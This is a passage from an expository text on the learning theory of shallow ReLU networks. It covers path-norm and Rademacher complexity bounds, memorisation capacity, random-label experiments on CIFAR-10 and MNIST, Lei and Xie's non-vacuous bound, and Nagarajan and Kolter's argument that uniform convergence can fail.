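3. Remove the absolute value. The largest |Z(u)| is at most the largest Z(u) plus the largest −Z(u), because neither is negative. Reversing all the coin flips turns one into the other, so they have the same average, and this step costs a factor of 2.
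4. Remove the ReLU. Replacing σ(u·x_i) by u·x_i in Z(u) cannot lower the average maximum.
5. Solve the linear problem. The largest value of u·(s₁x₁ + … + s_Nx_N) is the length of the vector in brackets. Its average squared length is N, because the cross terms cancel on average, so its average length is at most √N.

Dividing by N gives

R ≤ 2B/√N.

Step 4 is called contraction. To see why it works, fix every coin flip except the first and let A(u) be the rest of the sum. Averaged over the first flip, the maximum is half the largest value of

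A(u) + A(v) + σ(u·x₁) − σ(v·x₁)

over all pairs u and v. A ReLU never changes by more than its argument does, so the difference of the last two terms is at most |u·x₁ − v·x₁|. Swapping u and v doesn't change A(u) + A(v), so we can drop the absolute value. What remains is the average maximum with u·x₁ in place of σ(u·x₁). Repeating this for each example removes all the ReLUs.

The width drops out in step 2 because, for any given coin flips, a network does best by putting its whole path norm on the single most useful unit, so adding more units does not help.

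The bound can be improved by at most a constant factor. Since t = σ(t) − σ(−t), two ReLUs with total path norm B can compute (B/2)u·x for any unit vector u. These linear functions alone have a Rademacher complexity of at least B/(2√(2N)), which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of 5.7. Lei and Xie use the same identity to prove a lower bound.

We can include biases by treating each one as the weight of an additional input that always equals 1. This raises the length of the inputs from 1 to √2 and the bound to 2√2·B/√N. The biases then count towards the lengths |w_j|.

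Another version of the bound suits inputs with many coordinates of similar size. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) measures each weight vector by the sum of the absolute values of its entries instead of its length. If Q is the resulting path norm and no input coordinate exceeds 1 in size, the bound is 2Q√(2 ln(2d)/N). Only step 5 changes, because the best u now has all its weight on one coordinate. Suppose each hidden unit reads a single pixel of a 784-pixel image and all pixel values are close to 1. Then Q equals B, but the inputs have length about 28, so the first bound is about seven times larger than the second.

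### From margins to error rates

A bound on real-valued outputs does not directly limit classification errors, because a slight change in an output can change its sign. *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2022) describes the usual solution, which is to require a margin. The margin of a network f on an example x with label y is y·f(x). The ramp loss is 1 if the margin is negative, 0 if it is at least a chosen threshold γ > 0, and falls linearly in between. It is at least the classification error and at most the error we get by counting every margin below γ as a mistake.

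The slope of the ramp is 1/γ, so by contraction the Rademacher complexity of the loss is at most 2B/(γ√N). For losses between 0 and 1, the general guarantee adds twice the Rademacher complexity to the training loss. With probability at least 1−δ, every network with path norm at most B therefore satisfies

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + 4B/(γ√N) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

Only the ratio B/γ matters, because multiplying all the output weights by the same number scales B and γ by the same factor. The bound requires B and γ to be fixed before seeing the data. To use a trained network's own path norm, we can apply the bound to B = 1, 2, 4 and so on, dividing δ among these values. If the path norm is at least 1, this at most doubles the main term and adds a small extra term.

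With 10,000 examples, the bound is vacuous once B reaches about 25 times the margin γ, and it is below 10% only if B is less than about 2.2γ. For a fixed ratio B/γ, the bound falls in proportion to 1/√N.

As an example, suppose that the first two coordinates of the input are p and q, and the label is + when they have the same sign and − otherwise. No single threshold neuron can represent this rule. Four ReLUs can, because

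½(|p + q| − |p − q|)

has the sign of pq and size min(|p|, |q|), and |t| is σ(t) + σ(−t). Each unit has a weight vector of length √2 and an output weight of size ½, so the path norm is 2√2, or 2.83. If |p| and |q| are always at least 0.3, dividing the output by 0.3 gives a margin of at least 1 on every input and a path norm of 9.43.

Suppose a learner returns the network with the smallest path norm among those with a margin of at least 1 on all the training data. The network's path norm is at most 9.43, regardless of its width and the number of other input coordinates. With 95% confidence, its test error is at most 39% after 10,000 examples and 3.9% after a million. The growth-function bound for 100 inputs and 100 ReLUs was 50% at a million examples, and it becomes vacuous if the width increases without limit.

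Finding the network with the smallest path norm may be hard, however. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) considers inputs whose d coordinates are each +1 or −1, and measures weight vectors by the sum of their entries' absolute values. Under an assumption about the difficulty of random constraint problems, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every function that a shallow network computes with margin 1 and a path norm of d·log d, even though learning these functions requires only a polynomial number of examples in d.

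### The weight that memorisation needs

The bound 2B/√N also limits memorisation. Suppose that networks with path norm at most B can fit every labelling of N inputs of length 1 with a margin of at least 1. By the argument in the first section, their Rademacher complexity is then at least 1, which requires

B ≥ √N/2.

A network with path norm B can memorise at most 4B²/γ² inputs with margin γ, whatever its width and however the inputs are arranged. Memorising 10,000 inputs with margin 1 therefore requires a path norm of at least 50.

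The requirement is almost as strong for a typical labelling. If networks with path norm at most B can fit random labels with margin 1 at least half the time, the Rademacher complexity is at least ½, because the maximum in its definition is never negative. This gives B ≥ √N/4. Allowing an approximate fit also weakens the requirement only by a constant factor. Bubeck and colleagues consider networks that only remove half of the squared error on ±1 labels. The average of y_i f(x_i) is then at least ¼, so fitting every labelling this well still requires a path norm of at least √N/8.

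For some inputs, a path norm of order √N is enough to fit the labels. If the N inputs are orthogonal, we can give one ReLU the sum of the positive inputs as its weight vector and another the sum of the negative inputs, with output weights +1 and −1. The network then outputs +1 on positive examples and −1 on negative ones, and its path norm is at most √(2N), or 141 for 10,000 examples. Orthogonal inputs require at least as many dimensions as examples.

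The known memorising networks can have much larger weights in fewer dimensions. Bubeck and colleagues compare the total weight, which is the path norm with biases included, of three constructions on random points on the unit sphere. The table omits constants and logarithms in N and d.

| Construction | Hidden units | Total weight | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum-type | 4N/d | at least N²/√d | exact |
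| Kernel | (N/d)·log(1/ε) | at least N√N | squared error ε |
| Harmonic | N/(dε) | √N | squared error ε, capped at 1 per example |

For N = 10,000 and d = 100, the first two formulas give ten million and one million.

The earlier Baum-type network is built from derivative neurons, which have output weights of ±1/δ. The correction of size δ must not switch a unit on or off for any training example. A random point is typically about 1/√d from a given hyperplane through the data, so the closest of N points is only about 1/(N√d) away. So δ can be at most about 1/(N√d), which makes the weight of each neuron about N√d. With about N/d neurons, the total weight is about N²/√d.

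The kernel construction also uses small corrections, but it chooses the main weight vector of each pair at random. The correction is the sum of the inputs for which the unit is on, each multiplied by its label. Because this vector is long, δ has to be about √d/(N√N), and the total weight comes to N√N.

The harmonic network avoids small values of δ. Suppose a neuron has weights w + av and output weight 1/a. If a is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the terms of even order in v cancel on average. The first-order term, which fits the labels, remains, but so do the higher odd-order terms, which are negligible only if v is small. If a is instead a random complex number of size 1, every term except the first-order one averages to zero, so v can be large. A real network cannot contain complex weights, and the ReLU has no suitable extension to complex numbers, so Bubeck and colleagues carry out the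 argument for a polynomial activation and then write the polynomial as an average of ReLUs. They add these ReLUs one at a time, choosing each to correlate with the part of the labels that the network does not yet fit.

Their result assumes that N grows no faster than a fixed power of d and that no two inputs are strongly aligned. It determines the growth rate for approximate fits up to powers of log N, but those powers are very large for 10,000 points in 100 dimensions.

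The margin guarantee is vacuous at the path norm that memorisation requires. With path norm B = √N/2 and margin γ = 1, its main term is 2. For this term to be below 10%, the path norm must be below √N/40, one twentieth of the norm needed to memorise the data.

### Bounding the weights and the width together

The path norm limit does not depend on the number of units, so it does not prevent a very small network with large weights from memorising a lot of data. For ReLU networks, the VC dimension limit prevents this. Other activations may have no such limit, and a few units with a saw-like activation can fit any number of points. Montanari and Zhong (2022), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, show that these constructions fail if the weights are bounded and the network must fit with a margin.

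They take N inputs with independent Gaussian coordinates, and random labels. Each hidden unit has a weight vector of length at most L, and the output weights together have length at most L√k. Suppose that, with some fixed probability, such a network can reach a margin of δ on a fixed share of the examples that is larger than one half. Then N is at most of order

kd·log(Ld/δ).

The proof replaces each weight with a value on a fine grid. A network has about kd weights, so if each can take a number of values polynomial in Ld/δ, the logarithm of the number of grid networks is of order kd·log(Ld/δ). For any one of these networks, the probability of getting clearly more than half of N random labels right falls exponentially in N. If N is much larger than kd·log(Ld/δ), it is therefore unlikely that any grid network does so.

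If L and 1/δ are at most polynomial in d, the limit is of order kd·log d. It goes to infinity as δ goes to zero, and the saw-like activations make this unavoidable.

For wide networks, Montanari and Zhong's limit is often much stricter than the path norm limit. The path norm in their class can be as large as L²k, and the inputs have length about √d, so the path norm limit for ReLU networks can reach about 4L⁴k²d/δ² examples. With constant L and δ, this grows like k²d, while Montanari and Zhong's limit grows like kd·log d. When the weights are small, the path norm limit is stricter.

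A lower limit comes close to this upper limit. Montanari and Zhong study the neural tangent model, which keeps the hidden weights w_j at their random initial values and fits a linear function of small changes to them. When kd exceeds N multiplied by a certain power of log(kd), this model can almost certainly fit any real labels on N random points on a sphere. A network with 2k hidden units can approximate the model arbitrarily closely. The result assumes that N grows no faster than a fixed power of d and that the activation is not a low-degree polynomial.

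### Which norms are enough

In practice, people rarely limit the path norm directly. They commonly use weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of all squared weights to the training loss. Neyshabur and colleagues show that for shallow ReLU networks this amounts to penalising the path norm. For each unit, |a_j|² + |w_j|² is at least 2|a_j||w_j|, with equality if |a_j| = |w_j|, and rescaling the unit can always make them equal without changing the function. The smallest sum of squares needed to compute a function is therefore twice the smallest path norm.

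The general result bounds the Rademacher complexity for a family of norms indexed by p and q. Each norm is computed by taking the ℓ_p norm of the weights entering each unit (the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of their absolute values), then the ℓ_q norm of these values across each layer, and multiplying the results for the two layers. If 1/p + 1/q is at least 1, the bound does not depend on the width k. Otherwise it grows like k^(1 − 1/p − 1/q).

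Weight decay corresponds to p = q = 2, which just satisfies the condition. Limiting the length of each unit's weight vector separately corresponds to p = 2 and q = ∞, and the bound then grows like √k. The network's output can actually grow at this rate. For example, a network can have k copies of the same hidden unit, each with a weight vector of length 1 and an output weight of 1/√k. The output unit's weight vector then also has length 1, but the network's output is √k times that of a single hidden unit.

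Another candidate is the spectral norm of W, the matrix whose rows are the vectors w_j. This norm is the largest factor by which W can lengthen an input. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is at least as large and can be up to √min(k, d) times as large. For a linear activation, bounding the spectral norm and the length of the output weights is enough, because the network then computes a linear function with a bounded weight vector.

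For ReLU networks, bounding the spectral norm of the weights is not enough to remove the dependence on width. Vardi and colleagues prove that if the spectral norm is at most S and the output weights have length at most A, then a class of networks of width k can shatter at least on the order of kA²S²/γ² inputs of length 1 with margin γ, provided the input dimension d is large enough. They explain that an activation with a kink at zero can greatly increase the spectral norm of a matrix. For instance, a k by k matrix with random entries ±1/√k typically has a spectral norm bounded by a constant, but taking absolute values makes every entry 1/√k and raises the spectral norm to √k.

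If we bound the Frobenius norm by F instead, the Rademacher complexity is at most of order AF/√N, up to logarithmic factors, for any activation with slope at most 1 that is zero at zero. The rescaling proof works only for activations like the ReLU, so Vardi and colleagues use a different argument.

They also find two cases in which bounding the spectral norm suffices. One is a sufficiently smooth activation. The square function shows why. The output Σa_j(w_j·x)² equals xᵀMx with M = WᵀDW, where D is the diagonal matrix of output weights. Its Frobenius norm is at most S²A, because multiplying D by a matrix of spectral norm S increases its Frobenius norm by at most a factor of S. The network is therefore a linear function of the products of pairs of input coordinates, with a coefficient vector of length at most S²A, and

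R ≤ AS²/√N.

For an activation with the power series c₁t + c₂t² + …, their general bound is

R ≤ A(|c₁|S + |c₂|S² + …)/√N.

This can be very large for activations that resemble a ReLU. They consider a smooth version of the ReLU that approaches the ReLU as its parameter r increases. For S = 1, they estimate that the sum in brackets is 2.0 at r = 1 and about 13,700 at r = 3.

The other case is a convolutional layer, in which every hidden unit applies the same weights to a different patch of the input. If the activation has slope at most 1 and is zero at zero, and no input coordinate belongs to more than P patches, R is at most √(2P)·AS/√N. For 5 by 5 patches that shift by one pixel at a time, P is 25, however large the image is. If the network outputs the maximum over the patches instead of a weighted sum, the required number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of patches. Vardi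 and colleagues prove that this dependence is unavoidable.

It is not known how much a small input dimension reduces the number of examples needed. With a Frobenius bound, the class can shatter at most on the order of (AF/γ)² inputs with margin γ, up to logarithms. For fixed d, Vardi and colleagues prove only a lower limit of order min(kd, √d·AF/γ), also up to logarithms. The harmonic network suggests that the reduction is small if the number of random points N grows like a fixed power of d, since the network fits almost all of them with a weight of about √N.

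### Distance from the initial weights

A wide network can have a large path norm before any training. Suppose it starts with 10,000 hidden units, random weight vectors of length 1 and output weights of ±1/100. Its path norm is 100, so with 10,000 examples and a margin of 1 the main term of the guarantee is 4. Because training may change each weight only slightly, later bounds depend on how far the hidden weights have moved from their initial values W₀.

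In the formulas below, |a| is the length of the output weight vector, ‖W₀‖ is the spectral norm of the initial weights, and D is the Frobenius norm of W − W₀. Each formula, divided by √N, bounds the generalisation gap for inputs of length 1, up to constants, logarithms and the term in δ. Most of the formulas come from a comparison by Lei and Xie.

| Activation | Quantity to divide by √N |
|---|---|
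| ReLU, counting parameters | √(kd) |
| ReLU | the path norm, Σ\|a_j\|\|w_j\| |
| Slope at most 1 | \|a\|·‖W‖_F |
| ReLU | \|a\|(‖W₀‖ + D) + √k |
| Slope at most 1 | \|a\|(‖W₀‖ + D), with a logarithm of the width |
| Smooth, slope at most 1 | 1 + \|a\|(‖W₀‖ + D(1 + ‖W₀‖)) |

The last three rows use the spectral norm of the initial weights, which is much smaller than their Frobenius norm. With 784 inputs, the initial weights in the example have a Frobenius norm of 100 and a spectral norm of about 4.6.

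The bound in the last row, from Magen and Shamir's *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023), does not depend on the width, not even logarithmically. It requires that D is at least 2 and that the slope of the activation changes at a bounded rate, which excludes the ReLU. Magen and Shamir do not know whether this smoothness is necessary. Lei and Xie's own bound replaces |a|·D with a path norm measured from the initial weights.

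These results require an activation that acts on each hidden unit separately. Magen and Shamir also study networks that apply an arbitrary function g with slope at most 1 to the whole list Wx. If W₀ = 0, the number of examples needed to reach accuracy ε grows exponentially in (D/ε)², up to logarithms, but does not depend on the width. If W₀ is not zero, no finite number is enough for all widths, even if ‖W₀‖ is only 2√2·ε and D is at most 1. In their construction, W₀x_i encodes the index i of an input, and a small change to the weights adds an encoding of all the labels. The fixed function g then recovers the i-th label.

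A network can memorise data with a small D even if its total weight is large. In the neural tangent model with ReLUs, each example corresponds to a vector of length about 0.7, and the output is a linear function of this vector. If the output weights have total length 1, the coefficients are the changes in the hidden weights. Montanari and Zhong show that for random inputs, with N between about d and d² up to logarithmic factors and enough hidden units, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between these vectors is about ¼. The smallest changes that fit labels of ±1 therefore have a total squared length of at most about 4N, so D is at most about 2√N.

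This is close to the minimum for a linear model. Step 5 of the path norm argument bounds that model's Rademacher complexity by 0.7·D/√N, so fitting every labelling with margin 1 requires D to be at least about 1.4√N. The kernel construction of Bubeck and colleagues has total weight N√N and follows the same linear model. Most of that weight is in the large initial vectors, which keep the units from switching on or off and largely cancel in pairs.

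## Wide shallow networks trained on image data

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that ordinary image networks easily fit random labels on their training images. A bound that ignores the labels cannot give a useful guarantee for a network that does so. Researchers have since looked for a quantity that is small when a wide network learns real labels. A 2026 bound for shallow networks stays below 1 with over 200 million parameters.

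### The same network on true and random labels

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues cropped them to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, which gives 2,352 inputs. They trained each network once on the correct labels and once on random labels, with the same optimiser and settings. Two of the networks are convolutional, and the other two have only fully connected layers of 512 ReLUs. The table gives their accuracies without weight decay or other regularisation.

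| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.5% | 99.3% / 10.6% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.4% | 100% / 10.5% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.1% | 99.8% / 9.9% |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.8% | 100% / 9.8% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. The networks also fitted images whose pixels were pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on more than a million images with random labels from 1,000 classes.

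The gap between the shallow network's training and test error is 88.7 percentage points with random labels and 49.5 points with true labels. A bound on this gap that depends only on the architecture, the training images and the optimiser has the same value in both cases, so it must be at least about 89 points even for true labels. By the same reasoning, the bound for Inception must be at least 90 points, although its true-label gap is only 14 points.

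The ability to fit random labels rules out useful guarantees from the VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity of the whole class. It also rules out guarantees from uniform stability, which measures how much a trained network's loss can change when we replace one training example. Uniform stability depends only on the algorithm, so it can't distinguish true labels from random ones. Bounds based on parameter counts are vacuous even for much smaller networks, including one with 72 hidden units on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, according to *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017).

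The constructions for ReLU networks predict that the shallow network can represent the random labels. The nested half-space construction uses 44 ReLUs to fit any real labels on 50,000 points in general position in 2,352 dimensions, and a real label can encode one of ten classes. Zhang and colleagues use the same idea with one example per group, so their construction works for any distinct points. For N points in d dimensions, it uses N hidden units but only 2N + d weights, because all the units share one input weight vector. For CIFAR-10 this takes 50,000 units and 102,352 weights.

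The experiment also shows that ordinary training finds such a fit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* explains why this means the classical theory cannot be defended by claiming that training only reaches a small, simple part of the class. If the reachable part were simple, the generalisation gap would be small for every labelling. With random labels, the test error is high, so the training error would have to be high as well, but it is close to zero.

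Weight decay penalises the path norm of a shallow ReLU network, but Zhang and colleagues report that their fully connected networks still fitted random labels when trained with it. On the true labels, adding weight decay changed the shallow network's test accuracy from 50.5% to 50.4%.

A generalisation bound calculated from the trained weights can still be informative when the network can fit random labels. The weights that fit random labels may be larger than those that fit true labels, or farther from their initial values, so the bound can be small for true labels and large for random ones.

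### How many examples training can fit

The number of examples that a network can be trained to fit is a lower limit on what it can represent. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured this number in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* They trained a network on a small random sample until it reached 100% accuracy, then repeated this with larger samples, starting from new random weights each time, until the network failed to fit one. After a failure they tried three more random starts. To make sure that they had not stopped training too early, they required a small gradient, a stable loss and no direction in which the loss curved clearly downwards.

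Most of their experiments used 20 million synthetic images in ten classes. Fully connected networks could not fit as many images as they had parameters, even with correct labels. Convolutional networks could fit more images than they had parameters when the labels were correct, but far fewer images when the labels were random. The number of randomly labelled images that each type of network could fit grew roughly in proportion to its number of parameters.

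They also trained a convolutional network with 8-bit weights, which fitted one randomly labelled image for every four parameters. Each label was a random choice among ten classes, which carries 3.3 bits, so the network stored about 0.83 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found almost the same rate for small Transformers. A straight-line fit to their storage on random labels gives 0.78 bits per parameter (95% interval 0.77 to 0.83).

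These rates are within a small factor of what the shallow constructions guarantee. Nested half-spaces fit one example for every two parameters, or 1.7 bits per parameter for ten classes. The logarithmic factor in the VC dimension is not apparent in the measurements, but these depend on the particular data sets and on what training can reach, whereas the VC dimension concerns the most favourable set of points.

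Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples, fitted more images with correct labels than gradient descent on the full data set did. This advantage disappeared when the labels were random, so Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suspect that it comes from better generalisation.

They also found that networks tended to have a smaller generalisation gap the more their capacity with correct labels exceeded their capacity with random ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation between this percentage increase in capacity and the generalisation gap was −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for fully connected ones. This makes sense, because a network can exceed its random-label capacity only by using regularities in the data, and those regularities also help with new images. However, the correlation covers only two families of networks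 on one data set and does not provide a bound.

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) varied the width of a convolutional network and the number of CIFAR-10 images. The width needed to fit N random labels grew roughly as N^0.4. The number of parameters in their architecture grows roughly with the square of the width, so the number needed grew as about N^0.8, slightly slower than N. In a shallow network, the number of parameters is proportional to the width, so if the number needed grew at the same rate, the width would also have to grow as about N^0.8.

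Attri and Guth also found that memorising a larger data set took fewer passes through it. The number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy was close to a + b/N, where N is the number of images, a was 10.3 for true labels and 34.7 for random ones, and b was about 75,000 in both cases. With random labels, this is about 59 passes for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000. The network therefore does not memorise each image independently of the others, even when their labels are unrelated. Attri and Guth do not know the cause.

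Attri and Guth also disagree with Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues about noise images. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found these easier to fit than real images with random labels, as one would expect if random points in many dimensions lie far apart. Attri and Guth found that random pixels required the widest networks. They stopped training after 100 passes, and training was sometimes unstable on random pixels, which may explain the difference.

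Networks that fit the same random labels can be very different functions. Attri and Guth trained 20 copies of a network on the same random labels, starting from different random initial weights. The copies agreed on the training images but made confident, contradictory predictions on new ones. Copies trained on the true labels agreed on new images as well.

Measuring capacity by training a second network on random labels doubles the work. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* describes a method that needs less computation, in which a small extra output module learns random labels while the main network learns the true ones. As the width of a convolutional network varied, the module's accuracy closely followed that of a network trained entirely on random labels.

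### Wider networks move less

Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, trained shallow ReLU networks with up to 32,768 hidden units and about 100 million parameters. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, 128 units were enough to reach zero training error. Without weight decay, test error still kept falling as they made the networks wider.

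None of the earlier bounds follow this trend, because their quantities eventually grow with the width. The Frobenius norm of the hidden weights grows because a wider network starts with more random weights. Neyshabur and colleagues found that the distance D between the trained and the initial hidden weights shrinks as the width grows. A wide hidden layer already contains many useful random units, so training can fit the data by adjusting the output weights and changing each hidden unit only slightly.

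Their bound therefore gives each hidden unit two budgets: α_j for the length of its output weights and β_j for the distance its input weights may move. For one output and inputs of length 1, the main part of the bound on the Rademacher complexity is a constant times

(α₁β₁ + … + α_kβ_k)/√N.

A second part accounts for the initial weights. As with the path norm, the guarantee has to cover all possible budgets, which here adds a term of order √(k/N). With 13,007 images and 262,144 units, this term alone is about 4.5, up to constants and logarithms. Neyshabur and colleagues also prove a version without this term for very wide networks, but its main term is weaker.

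Their bound was the only one in their comparison on trained networks that decreased as the width grew. They express each bound as √(C/N), where C is an effective capacity, and above 1,024 units their C was lower than the one based on the VC dimension. The values of C were still much larger than the number of training examples, so the bounds were vacuous. For budgets with initial weights of zero, they also construct inputs on which the Rademacher complexity is at least a constant times the main part of their bound, so a better proof cannot remove that part.

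### A bound that stays below 1

Lei and Xie replace the separate budgets with a single number, the path norm of the distance from initialisation:

κ = |a₁||w₁ − w₁⁰| + … + |a_k||w_k − w_k⁰|,

where w_j⁰ is the initial weight vector of unit j. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality κ is at most |a|·D, and it can be much smaller. If all output weights are 1/√k and only one hidden unit moves, κ is smaller than |a|·D by a factor of √k.

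The usual path norm argument rescales each ReLU to a unit weight vector, which is no longer possible when we measure from w_j⁰. The proof has to work differently:

1. Write the output as the sum of a_jσ(w_j⁰·x), which uses only the initial hidden weights, plus the sum of a_j[σ(w_j·x) − σ(w_j⁰·x)], which contains all the changes. The first sum is linear in the output weights, so the argument for linear functions bounds its complexity by |a|√S/N, where S is the sum of σ(w_j⁰·x_i)² over all units and images.
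2. In the sum of changes, divide each change by the distance |w_j − w_j⁰| and multiply by it again. This pulls out κ. What remains is the largest correlation with coin flips that any single unit can achieve per unit of distance.
3. Sort the possible distances into bands, each reaching twice as far as the one before. Within a band the distance varies by at most a factor of 2, so we can treat it as constant and apply contraction. Each unit then has a complexity of at most 2/√N in each band. Changes too small for any band add at most √5·κ/√N in total.
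4. Take the maximum over all units and bands. This costs an extra term of order √(ln(kK)/N), where K is the number of bands and itself grows only logarithmically.

The logarithm of the width appears in step 4 because each unit starts from a different point and so has its own set of possible changes. With the ordinary path norm, all units share the same set of possible functions, so the width has no effect. The proof only requires the activation to have bounded slope, so it is not limited to ReLUs.

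For two classes and images of length 1, the bound on the gap between test and training loss becomes

2(|a|+1)√S/N + 2(κ+1)(2 + √5 + c√λ)/√N + 3√(ln(P/δ)/(2N)).

The loss is the ramp loss with margin 1. The number λ is the largest average squared projection of the images onto any single direction, and it is at most 1. The factor c grows like √(ln k) and is about 11.5 at 262,144 units. P is a product of small powers of κ, |a| and D, and it enters only through its logarithm. The 1s are added because the proof rounds each norm up to a whole number so that the guarantee holds for all weights at once.

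Lei and Xie calculated this bound for shallow ReLU networks on two tasks:

| | Digits 1 against 7 (MNIST) | Aeroplanes against cars (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 13,007 | 10,000 |
| Inputs | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Hidden units | 64 to 262,144 | 64 to 131,072 |
| Parameters at the largest width | about 268 million | about 134 million |
| Longest training | 20 passes | 50 passes |

Even the narrowest network has over 65,000 parameters, about five times the number of digit images. Each network was trained with SGD from five random starts. Eight earlier bounds, including the VC bound, the ordinary path norm bound and that of Neyshabur and colleagues, were calculated with all their constants for comparison. Only the new bound stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks. The path norm from initialisation was much smaller than the ordinary path norm and hardly changed with the width.

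Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound for ReLU networks. Consider all networks with output weights of length at most A and hidden weights within distance D of their initial values, and let r be the length of the shortest initial weight vector. For inputs of length 1 and D ≥ r, the Rademacher complexity is at least

A(D − r)/(4√2·√N) + A√S/(2√2·N).

For the first part, we set all output weights to zero except that of the unit with the shortest initial weight vector. Moving this vector to the origin takes distance r, and from there it can reach any vector of length up to D − r. The class therefore contains every single ReLU with a weight vector of at most that length. Since t = σ(t) − σ(−t), the complexity of these ReLUs is at least half that of linear functions with the same length bound. For the second part, we keep the hidden weights fixed and vary only the output weights.

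The upper and lower bounds agree up to a factor of order √(ln k), but at 262,144 units the coefficient of A·D in the upper bound is 24 to 90 times the one in the lower bound, depending on λ. The lower bound applies to the class of networks limited by A and D, in which κ can be as large as A·D, so it does not show that the upper bound is tight for networks with much smaller κ.

### How far below 1

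A bound below 1 is a weak guarantee for a task with two classes, because random guessing has an error of 50%. Lei and Xie state only that their values are below 1. The formula gives a bound of at least about 12% for the digits and 14% for the photographs at 95% confidence, even if κ and |a| were zero. Since the bound is below 1 on the digits, κ is at most about 12.

For comparison, a single threshold neuron with 1,024 inputs that separated all 13,007 digit images would have a growth-function bound of 96%, using Cover's exact count. Lei and Xie's bound for a network with 268 million parameters is therefore in the range that classical theory gives for a model with about a thousand. Testing on 1,000 held-out images would give a far better estimate, because the error on those images would be at most 3.9 percentage points below the true error, with 95% confidence.

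The formula also bounds only the generalisation gap, so we have to add the training loss to get a guarantee for the test error. This loss counts every image with a margin below 1 at least partly as a mistake. It is not negligible here, because Lei and Xie stopped training as soon as the training error was below 0.1 or the passes ran out. The networks may still misclassify some training images, so they may not interpolate the training data. Further training would probably move the weights farther from their initial values and increase κ.

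Both tasks are easy. Ones and sevens differ in a single stroke, but a simple rule separates most of them, and a network can learn such a rule with small changes to its weights. By contrast, a shallow network that Zhang and colleagues trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes misclassified about half of the new images, so no valid bound on its test error could be small.

Lei and Xie trained only on true labels. If one of their networks fitted random labels with a margin of 1, its training loss would be zero and its test error 50%, so the bound would have to be at least 50%. Only larger norms, mainly a larger κ, could make it that large. Neyshabur and colleagues compared true and random labels on their own networks. After they divided the margins by their complexity measure, the margin distributions differed in the same way as the test errors.

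The comparison leaves out PAC-Bayes bounds, which had reached much smaller values nine years earlier. These bounds apply to a network whose weights we draw at random from a distribution around the trained ones, and they are small if this distribution is close to one chosen before training. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) credits Dziugaite and Roy with the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks, which were between 16% and 22% on MNIST in 2017. Unlike PAC-Bayes bounds, Lei and Xie's bound covers the trained network itself and every other setting of its weights.

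## Models for which uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) prove in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that for some models no uniform bound like Lei and Xie's can work. Training these models almost always produces a classifier with a small test error, but every two-sided uniform convergence bound, which limits how far test error can be above or below training error, is close to 1. This is true even if the class contains only the classifiers that training returns.

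### Norms that grow with the sample

Nagarajan and Kolter first studied how norm bounds change with the number of training examples, N. They trained fully connected ReLU networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, updating the weights after every image, and stopped once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. As N increased, the test error fell like N^−0.43, but the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as N^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew like N. Norm bounds have such quantities in the numerator, and the two bounds they calculated grew at least as fast as N^0.68. By contrast, even a vacuous bound based on counting parameters falls like 1/√N.

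Measuring distance from a better centre than the initial weights did not help, because two networks with the same initial weights, trained on different random samples, also ended farther apart as N increased. But the size of the effect depends on the training procedure. With batches of 32 images, the bounds fell like N^−0.23, which is still slower than the test error at N^−0.44.

### The smallest possible class

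One could hope to repair such bounds by choosing a smaller class. Nagarajan and Kolter consider the smallest class that still gives a guarantee:

1. Choose a collection of samples of size N that has a total probability of at least 1−δ.
2. Train on each sample in the collection, and let H be the set of resulting classifiers.
3. Find the largest difference between the test error of a classifier in H and its error on a sample in the collection.

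The tightest uniform convergence bound is the smallest value that any choice of collection gives. The bound fails because Step 3 pairs every classifier with every sample, including samples it was not trained on.

### A linear classifier with noisy inputs

Nagarajan and Kolter's main example uses a model with no hidden layer. Each input consists of a few signal coordinates and d noise coordinates, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√N. The noise part ξ is Gaussian with variance 32/d in each coordinate, so its squared length is close to 32.

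The weights start at zero, and one pass of gradient descent is equivalent to Hebb's rule. The signal weights become 2Nu, and the noise weights become y₁ξ₁ + … + y_Nξ_N.

Suppose N = 1,000 and d = 1,000,000. The table shows the classifier's output multiplied by the true label, so a positive total means a correct answer. The ±1 term comes from the noise in the other training examples and has a standard deviation of 32√(N/d).

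| Input | Signal | Its own noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 ± 1 |
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 ± 1 |
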